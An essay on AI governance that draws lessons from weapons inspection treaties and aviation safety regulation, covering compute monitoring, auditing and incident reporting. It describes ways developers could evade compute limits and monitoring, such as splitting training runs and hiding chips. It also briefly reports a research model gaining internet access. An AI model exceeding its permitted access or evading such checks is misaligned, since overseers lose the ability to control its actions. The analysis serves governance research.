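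### Did the inspectors make the difference?

People who want an AI treaty often argue that it will need inspections, because the BWC, which had none, was violated on a huge scale, while the CWC, which had them, largely held. Wasil and colleagues reach the same conclusion from five agreements: the BWC, the CWC, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate their export controls. They describe each one's purpose, powers and governance, and at least one case of non-compliance. In their view, inspection powers were vital to the nuclear and chemical bodies, and the lack of them undermined the BWC.

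Each of the five agreements has involved a violation or an accusation of bad faith, so the study can't show that inspected treaties are violated less. The study also lists the OPCW's authority to conduct challenge inspections among the powers that played "crucial roles", although nobody has ever used that authority. The threat of an inspection could still deter cheating, but evidence of that would have to come from governments that considered cheating and decided against it, and the study has none.

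Governments also valued the two kinds of weapon differently. Nixon gave up biological weapons before there was a treaty, on advice that they were nearly useless, so the United States was willing to accept a ban it could not verify. It took chemical weapons more seriously and wanted inspections before it would give them up. By the time it had inspections, it no longer wanted most of its chemical weapons. In 1985, twelve years before the CWC came into force, Congress ordered the Army to destroy its ageing chemical stockpile, so some of those 72,300 tonnes would have been destroyed without the treaty.

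Industry also responded differently to the two treaties. American chemical companies helped work out the CWC's inspection rules and lobbied for the treaty, which restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay out. Drug and biotechnology companies were much more hostile to inspections under the BWC. Perhaps the CWC got strong verification because the companies facing inspection were willing to accept it.

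In three cases, cheating came to light before inspectors found it. Defectors exposed Biopreparat. In Wasil and colleagues' nuclear case, an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and inspectors confirmed it afterwards. In Syria, attacks on towns had already claimed victims when the OPCW reported on them. Inspectors were good at checking what a government had declared and at following up a tip.

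Inspections would still have been valuable. The argument over Sverdlovsk lasted more than a decade because outsiders could not inspect the site. When British and American experts finally visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, they left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth, although their hosts denied everything. Inspections might also have reduced the motive to cheat. Alibek later wrote that Soviet officials believed the Americans had secretly kept their own programme, and regular visits to American laboratories could have weakened that belief. This history supports including inspectors in an AI agreement, but gives little reason to expect them to find a hidden project without help.

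### What an inspection gives away

The two American objections of 2001 fit a theory that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman published in 2020 in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arms races are expensive, so rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to build less. Coe and Vaynman argue that they seldom do because monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but whatever it reveals can also help an enemy. If one side needs more monitoring to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both would prefer one.

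One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing UN inspectors, because the access they needed to verify this would also have helped anyone planning to bomb the country or kill its leader. The Baruch Plan had run into the same problem in 1946.

The trade-off may explain why chemical weapons were easier to inspect than biological ones. A plant that makes an ingredient of mustard gas isn't especially secret, and inspectors can test for particular compounds. In a biotechnology laboratory, the equipment for making a vaccine is much the same as the equipment for making a weapon, so inspectors would need to see more. The owner would also risk more by letting them in, because the valuable secret may be the organism itself.

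The BWC still has no verification system. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering an AI verification system. AI could help search publications, trade records and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme. But it would depend on the data that governments provided or spies collected, and would face the old problem of telling a defensive laboratory from an offensive one.

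A working group has been negotiating ways to strengthen the convention in seven areas, including compliance and verification. After its August 2026 session, it had five negotiating days left before reporting to a review conference in 2027, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) by NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. Delegates had made the most progress on a body to follow developments in science, but remained divided over controls on transfers of materials and technology. In December the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) dismisses attempts to add AI to the negotiations,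 calling proposals for an agreement on AI-made biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

### A chemical plant and a data centre

Most proposals for an AI treaty call for inspections of compute, the chips and data centres behind AI models. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that the chips perform. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) explicitly uses the CWC as one of its models. It treats chips much as the OPCW treats the ingredients of chemical weapons, as countable inputs that a dangerous product requires.

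Suppose the factory makes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and textile dyes but is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, so the factory may make and sell it under supervision. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of limits on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from MIRI that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are severe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much compute as the ban would allow.

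Next, if the factory makes more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year, its government has to declare the amount to the OPCW. A data centre would declare its chips, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would check the declarations against a global registry of chips made and sold. Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. They don't trust voluntary declarations, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Intelligence agencies and police would therefore have to find existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption and informants.

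Inspectors at a chemical factory compare the books with the equipment and can take samples to check that nobody has been making a Schedule 1 agent. At a data centre, inspectors can count the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, rates physical inspection as possible today. But a count doesn't show what the chips have been used for, because a chip keeps no record of past calculations unless somebody has logged them. A nerve agent, by contrast, can leave traces on a pipe long after production stops.

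A meter built into each chip could keep such a log. Ansari finds no working prototype, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. Software can already recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator isn't trying to fool it. Ansari's main finding is that the tools a treaty would need most tend to be the least developed. The EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on companies whose models are trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, still relies on those companies' own figures.

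Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is severe at this stage because an inspector with full access to a data centre might be able to copy the model, whereas inspecting a missile doesn't let anyone take it away. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for ways to avoid this problem. In one of their designs, devices vetted by both sides record the data passing between chips. A small computing cluster secured by both sides then checks whether the recordings match the work the operator declared, without showing anyone the model. They think every problem they found has a plausible solution, but say that until more research is done, cheats could probably evade the technical checks.

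The last step is to inspect sites that nobody has declared. Under the CWC, a government can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious chemical plant. Al Ramiah and colleagues and Scher and colleagues both want the same power for data centres, although no government has ever been willing to use it under the CWC. A large data centre is at least hard to hide, because it draws a great deal of electricity and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect.

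If inspectors find a violation, the OPCW can suspend the member's rights and refer the case to the Security Council, which can deadlock. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to avoid this by building enforcement into the hardware, so that chips slow down or stop when a licence is withdrawn. No weapons inspectorate has had such a power. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist it, because it would give the few countries that make them, above all the United States, control over everyone else's computing. Inspectors with this power could also lose the cooperation they depend on for everything else.

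Chip companies might still support some of this. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States now restricts exports of its best chips to whole countries, and that reliable checks on how buyers use the chips could allow more sales. The chemical industry had a similar interest in the CWC.

### Copied models and counted chips

Vermeer's warning that anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them also applies to a treaty. Mustard gas is gone once it is destroyed, but a government could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a few hard drives. Companies also cannot recall models they have already published.

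Advocates of compute controls reply that they would inspect the chips rather than the models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The aim of such a treaty would be to stop anyone from training a more dangerous model, and it would do little about models that already exist.

How long the reply remains valid depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which their draft would leave unmonitored, could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would be monitoring ordinary computers.

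Developers can also get around a fixed limit. They can train a large model in secret and use it to teach a smaller, legal one, or let a finished model use more computation on each answer. They can also divide up the training. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could in theory have been disguised as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers scattered across continents, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the most advanced models.

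Hidden chips may also matter more than hidden poison. The poison that Britain accuses Russia of making can kill individuals but does little to change the balance between armies, which is one reason the CWC can survive violations of this size. An AI treaty could tolerate a small secret project only as long as small projects can't produce a dangerous model, and each gain in efficiency makes that less certain.

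Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some AI research as well as large training runs. Such a ban would lack much of what made the CWC a good model, because inspectors can't count ideas, and whether research is forbidden would often depend on its purpose, as it does under the BWC. Their draft treaty would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and they are reassured that, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work. But Biopreparat also had tens of thousands of staff, and it operated for 16 years before a defector described it in detail. AI researchers are easier to reach than Soviet microbiologists were, and a treaty could protect and reward those who speak up. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the simplest measures to set up, but they call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on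 how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

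## Safety rules for a civil technology: aviation

Aviation regulators oversee a product that nearly everyone wants, unlike weapons inspectors, who look for things that nobody is supposed to have. The regulators try to make aircraft safe without grounding them, mainly through certification, a formal finding by an authority that a product, operator or country meets a set standard. Unlike a ban, certification lets people go ahead once they have shown that they meet the standard. It is stricter than a voluntary limit like the biologists' moratorium of 1974, because an airline without a certificate can't legally sell a seat.

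### Airliners as bombers

Governments first considered much more ambitious controls. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932, delegates trying to deal with bombing soon ran into a dual-use problem. If every country scrapped its bombers, a country with a big airline could fit bomb racks to its airliners and become the strongest air power in Europe. France proposed putting civil aviation under international control and reserving the heaviest bombers for the League of Nations. Waqar Zaidi, who also co-wrote the study of the Baruch Plan, traces these schemes in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) and treats the plan for atomic energy as a later attempt of the same kind.

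The worry proved reasonable in 1936, when German crews in Spain dropped bombs from the Junkers Ju 52, which Lufthansa flew as an airliner. But several important governments disliked the remedy. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force, so it did not want to share control of its airline as well, and Britain wanted to keep bombing rebels in its empire. Germany walked out of the talks in October 1933, and they petered out in 1934 without an agreement.

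### An industry that asked for rules

The arrangements that lasted had a commercial purpose. Until 1926 the United States had no federal safety rules for civil flying. Aircraft makers and operators lobbied for them because they thought flying would never become a proper business while the public considered it a stunt. Under the Air Commerce Act of May 1926, the Department of Commerce began to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Loke left this law out of the six cases and misdated it to 1962. It would have been an odd fit, since the companies wanted the government to regulate them.

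In late 1944, delegates from more than 50 countries met in Chicago to settle the rules for international flying after the war. Australia and New Zealand wanted an international body to own and run the main routes, but the other delegates rejected the idea. Under the Chicago Convention, each state keeps control of its own airspace and regulates its own airlines. The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 members, which sets minimum standards. Members recognise each other's certificates and licences if they were issued under rules at least as strict as ICAO's.

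The convention required much less of governments than the Geneva schemes had, and it excluded military aircraft. ICAO therefore never solved the problem that had worried the delegates in Geneva. This matters when people cite ICAO as a model for AI, because its success was in making a civil product safe among states that all wanted it.

### How the system works

A manufacturer must get a new aircraft's design approved. Engineers list the ways each system could fail and how bad the result would be. They have to show that a failure that would destroy the aircraft has a chance of around one in a billion per hour of flight.

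Aviation software has its own rules. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that for the most critical programs, engineers must be able to trace every requirement to the code and a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that can't be traced to a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works perfectly.

The airline needs a certificate too. Inspectors check how it trains its pilots, maintains its aircraft and runs its flights, and they keep checking after it starts flying.

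When an aircraft crashes, a separate body investigates. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board, whose purpose is to prevent similar crashes. It can recommend changes but can't write rules or punish anyone, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's maxim that "blame is the enemy of safety", because people who expect punishment keep quiet. Families can still sue, and on most international flights the airline owes compensation up to a fixed amount even if it did nothing wrong.

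Near-misses are far more common than crashes, and a 1974 accident led the United States to collect reports of them. That December, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before, but United's warning to its own pilots never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme in 1976. It removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person responsible reports them within ten days.

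Finally, ICAO checks the regulators themselves by auditing each country's oversight of aviation and publishing the results. It can't punish a country that does badly, but other governments can. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the FAA runs its own assessments against ICAO standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico, whose airlines could then keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. Mexico strengthened its aviation law and its regulator, and regained its rating in September 2023.

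### The safety record

In 2024 the economist Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. That made flying about 39 times safer. ICAO counted ten fatal accidents on scheduled flights in 2024, with 296 deaths, out of roughly 37 million departures. The risk of death is even lower on US airlines, at less than one in 98 million, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025).

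Not all of this is due to regulation. Jet engines became more reliable over the same decades, and navigation, weather forecasting and flight simulators all improved. There is better evidence for parts of the system where a crash led to a specific change. After the TWA accident, for instance, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and American airlines had far fewer such crashes afterwards.

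### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had passed the world's most respected certification process.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down by itself. Boeing left this software out of the pilots' manual. The software relied on a single sensor. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

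The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. During development Boeing made the plane's flight-control software much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. The FAA also reacted slowly. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX two days before the United States did.

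Delegation alone probably doesn't explain the failure, because the FAA had relied on manufacturers' engineers for decades while flying became safer. The agency relies on them because they know the aircraft best and it can't afford to hire equivalent experts of its own. Delegation becomes dangerous when the regulator can no longer tell whether the answers it gets are right. AI regulators would start in that position, because most of the people who understand frontier models well enough to write standards work for a small number of companies, as Trager and colleagues note.

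The crashes also show that auditing a country's aviation regulator can miss flaws in an aircraft it approves. The United States had one of the strongest regulators by any international measure, and other governments accepted its approval of the MAX largely for that reason.

### Aviation's own caution about AI

Researchers have drawn one lesson from how aviation companies use AI themselves. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) introduced *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a study Will Hunt had just published at Berkeley. Many people feared that competition would push companies to cut corners on AI safety, but most work on this was theoretical, so Hunt interviewed people in a highly competitive industry that uses a lot of automation. He found little sign of a race to the bottom and some sign of a "(long, slow) race to the top". Companies were funding safety research and standards while keeping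 advanced AI away from anything that could bring down an aircraft.

This is encouraging evidence about companies already subject to strict safety rules, but much weaker evidence about AI developers, most of which are not. Aviation companies were also cautious partly because they had no accepted way to get a neural network certified, so it is hard to tell from Hunt's study how much of their caution came from good judgement.

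Neural networks are still hard to certify for aviation. Zietsman explains that certifiers expect to trace each behaviour to a requirement, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data, and no line of code corresponds to a given decision. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021, covering the simplest uses, and originally planned guidance on full autonomy for 2028, according to Barr and Imroz (2025) in *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry*. EASA first proposed rules in 2025, with a second proposal due in 2026 to adapt them to each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Zietsman's own framework applies aviation's discipline to the written instructions that govern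 an AI system. Better instructions would surely help, but the model might still not follow them.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization, modelled on aviation's international structure, that would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would license and inspect its own AI developers, and the organisation would check whether the government's rules met an agreed minimum and whether it enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country would have to apply these restrictions to keep its certificate. They think this would make enforcement the default, whereas most treaties depend on somebody having the political will to punish a violator.

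The proposal avoids some of the trouble with weapons inspections. Foreign inspectors would mostly examine regulators, so a country with leading AI companies would have less reason to fear that the inspectors would steal a model. Like the agreement governments made at Chicago, which was limited to civil aviation, the proposal covers only civilian AI, on the grounds that arms control is slow and shouldn't hold up everything else.

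The trade sanction looks weaker for AI than for aircraft. An aircraft has to land, and officials can check it at the airport. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control and that export rules would have to adapt. It would also be hard to tell whether a company had used an uncertified model to help design a product.

Market size may be a bigger problem. Mexico had a strong reason to satisfy the FAA, because its airlines need American routes. But the United States and China build the most capable AI, and they are also the markets that other countries can least do without. Smaller countries would do themselves great harm by excluding American AI. The threat of exclusion would work best on countries that want to build frontier AI later. That would be of some use, but it wouldn't do much about the developers that cause the most concern now. *Advancing a Global Framework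 for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises ICAO's combination of standards, investigation and audits but concludes that AI governance can't simply copy existing institutions.

### Auditing companies

Other researchers have focused on the companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders should not have to trust AI developers who are "grading their own homework". They want independent auditors to see confidential material, interview staff and examine the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally.

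They define four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth. An audit at the first level could easily miss a failure like Boeing's deception of the FAA.

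An auditor paid by the company it audits has a similar conflict of interest to the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA. Brundage and colleagues recognise this, and suggest disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, research into other ways of paying auditors, and a body that can disqualify bad ones. These protections are sensible, but a new auditing industry with few customers will find it hard to stay independent.

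### Where the comparison breaks down

Aviation becomes safer by learning from accidents, which works only if accidents are common enough to study and small enough for the industry to survive. The worst accident in aviation history, a collision between two airliners at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, and the industry carried on and changed its procedures. Many AI failures are also small enough to learn from. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) mentions a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet, a fault that a company can fix and warn others about. But much of the concern about frontier AI is about disasters that might be too large to learn from afterwards. For those, a regulator would have to rely on near-misses, such as the research model that gained internet access at OpenAI in September 2026.

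Certifiers also need an agreed standard. Aircraft engineers have a target for the failure rate and accepted ways to show they have met it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, apply the methods used for flight controls to AI, and one of their opening questions is what the system is. This is fairly clear for an aircraft, but a general-purpose model can be a tutor in one product and run a company's servers in another, and a design that is safe for the first use may be unsafe for the second. Trager and colleagues' scheme depends on international agreement about minimum standards, so it can't supply those standards.

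AI systems also change faster than aircraft designs. The 737 first flew in 1967, and manufacturers have to seek approval for significant changes to a design. Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or the software around it. They propose that findings should expire automatically when their assumptions stop being true, and that software should monitor the fastest-changing parts. This could work for some properties, but a full design approval on aviation's timescale would usually describe a model that the company had already replaced.

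Airlines benefit from their competitors' safety because a crash at one airline frightens passengers at all of them. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, find that industry groups have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and hope that the new groups of AI companies can do the same. AI developers also share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would lead to harsh laws for all of them. But an airline gains little by hiding information that would help a rival prevent a crash, while details of an AI failure can reveal what a company's next model can do. Passengers also choose their airline and suffer if it is careless, whereas the victims of a cyberattack carried out with AI may never have used the model.

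### Reporting without design approval

Despite these difficulties, the AI industry could still borrow aviation's way of handling incidents. A company can report a failure even without an agreed standard for a safe model, and an investigator can study the version of the model that failed if the company has kept a copy.

According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), Michael Chatzipanagiotis argued in a 2026 law article that the EU AI Act's incident reporting system would improve if the EU separated reports from liability and created independent investigators, as aviation has done. Under the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), reports currently have two purposes, to help authorities spot dangerous patterns early and to make providers clearly accountable. Because of the second purpose, a company's lawyers will advise it to report as little as the law allows. Some accountability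 has to remain, though, and the Act allows fines for companies that fail to report, unlike aviation's voluntary scheme for near-misses.

Few other countries have got even this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents, and 78 confirmed gaps. Volunteers have built public databases of AI incidents, partly in imitation of aviation, but these mostly record incidents that journalists noticed. *From Incidents to Insights* points out that the databases also cover many unrelated industries and have no investigators.

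Investigators would also need something like a flight recorder. Ansari reports that Google's cloud platform already keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain powerful models, which provides part of such a record. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no such record, so investigators would often have to work without one.

The near-miss scheme may be the hardest part to copy for AI. American pilots report their own mistakes partly because doing so protects their licences. Engineers at AI companies have no licence to lose and usually have more to fear from their employer than from a regulator. Immunity from official penalties would help them little, so an AI scheme would have to protect them from being fired, or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.
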